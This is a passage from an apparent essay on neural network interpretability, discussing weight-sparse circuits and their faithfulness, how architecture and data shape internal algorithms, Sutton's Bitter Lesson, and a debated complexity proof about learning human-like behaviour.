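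One possible way round this drawback is to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. When Gao and colleagues changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had been used, and translated that change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

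### Independent tests of sparse networks

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment on English stories. Sparse networks had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the search for small circuits could also find ones that misrepresented the network. One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 units.

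Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can pick the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full network usually got such sentences right, but many circuits extracted from it always got them wrong. A designer who relied on one of those circuits would expect the network to fail on sentences it usually gets right.

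The researcher attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. This version of the search also set unused units to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. OpenAI's test of long lists is more convincing than the size of its circuits, because the full network made the predicted mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* adds that the explanations must hold across all the training text, so they do not depend on finding a circuit for one task. But a language model helps produce them, and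 good automatic explanations have misled researchers before, as the experiments with random transformers showed. Explaining weights one by one also does not show how they work together.

### What the wiring and the data settle

Ordinary design choices also influence a network's internal organisation. In the task with four digits, ordinary training produced a network that matched the algorithm in 88.8% of swaps on familiar combinations. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional wiring, which keeps information about each part of a picture in its own place. The match fell to 20.6% on new combinations, so the wiring encouraged the right organisation but did not guarantee it.

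Engineers can also let a program choose a network's wiring through automated architecture search, which trains networks with many different wirings and keeps the wirings that score best. The engineer can inspect the result, but she did not design it. If the score depends only on task performance, the search does not favour one algorithm over another that performs equally well.

Adding training examples has a similarly uncertain effect. In the four-digit task, it improved both the answers and the match with the algorithm. When Geiger and colleagues added examples while training BERT to compare sentences, the network's answers were perfect, but very few of its swaps matched the algorithm. Interchange intervention training achieved nearly 100% on both measures.

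The dispute over grid cells showed that the choice of outputs also matters. A harder task may leave fewer possible organisations, as Cao and Yamins argue, but the designer does not choose which ones remain.

### Does built-in structure lose in the end?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that building designers' own understanding into a system usually works less well in the long run than general methods that improve with more computation, above all search and learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision first tried to program what people know about these tasks. This helped for a while, but systems that relied more on search or learning overtook theirs as computers became cheaper. His examples of the earlier approach include edge detection in vision, the subject of Marr and Hildreth's theory.

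The drawbacks of sparse networks fit Sutton's view, as does the table for the four-digit task, where extra examples achieved nearly as much as training on the designers' algorithm. But his argument is about performance, and an engineer may accept a less capable network because she can predict when it will fail or remove its information about viruses. Sutton also acknowledges that successful networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution. His history gives good reason to expect that choosing a network's organisation will reduce its performance, but it does not show that a designer cannot choose it.

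In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argue almost the opposite about learning, that producing a system with human-like behaviour by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who may use any learning method and collect as many examples of people's behaviour as she has time for, and they assume that some program of limited length would behave as people do. The engineer only has to find a program whose responses are suitable noticeably more often than chance. For example, if a tenth of the possible responses in each situation are suitable, her program has to do noticeably better than 10%.

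The proof considers two kinds of data. A short program can produce perfectly suitable responses for one kind, while no short program can do noticeably better than chance for the other. A fast learning method that always succeeded when a good program existed could tell the two kinds apart, because it would find a good program for the first and fail on the second. But any fast way of telling them apart is known to give fast randomised solutions to every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

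Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every data source that meets its conditions, but human behaviour is one particular source and may have structure that makes it easier to learn. He argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for how every learning method favours some solutions over others.

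Defenders of the proof could answer that nobody has identified the structure that makes human behaviour easy to learn. Adolfi, who co-wrote the proof, and his colleagues defend their results about circuits similarly. But the proof sets such a low standard for success that it seems to rule out learning that already happens. Language models predict what people will write far better than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour cannot be as hard to learn as the worst cases. Learning may still be unable to reproduce everything people do.

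Even if the proof did apply to people, it would cover only engineers who have nothing but examples to learn from. A designer who can analyse part of a capacity can give the network the steps she understands, as Geiger and colleagues did with the pointer, which leaves a smaller problem to solve by training.
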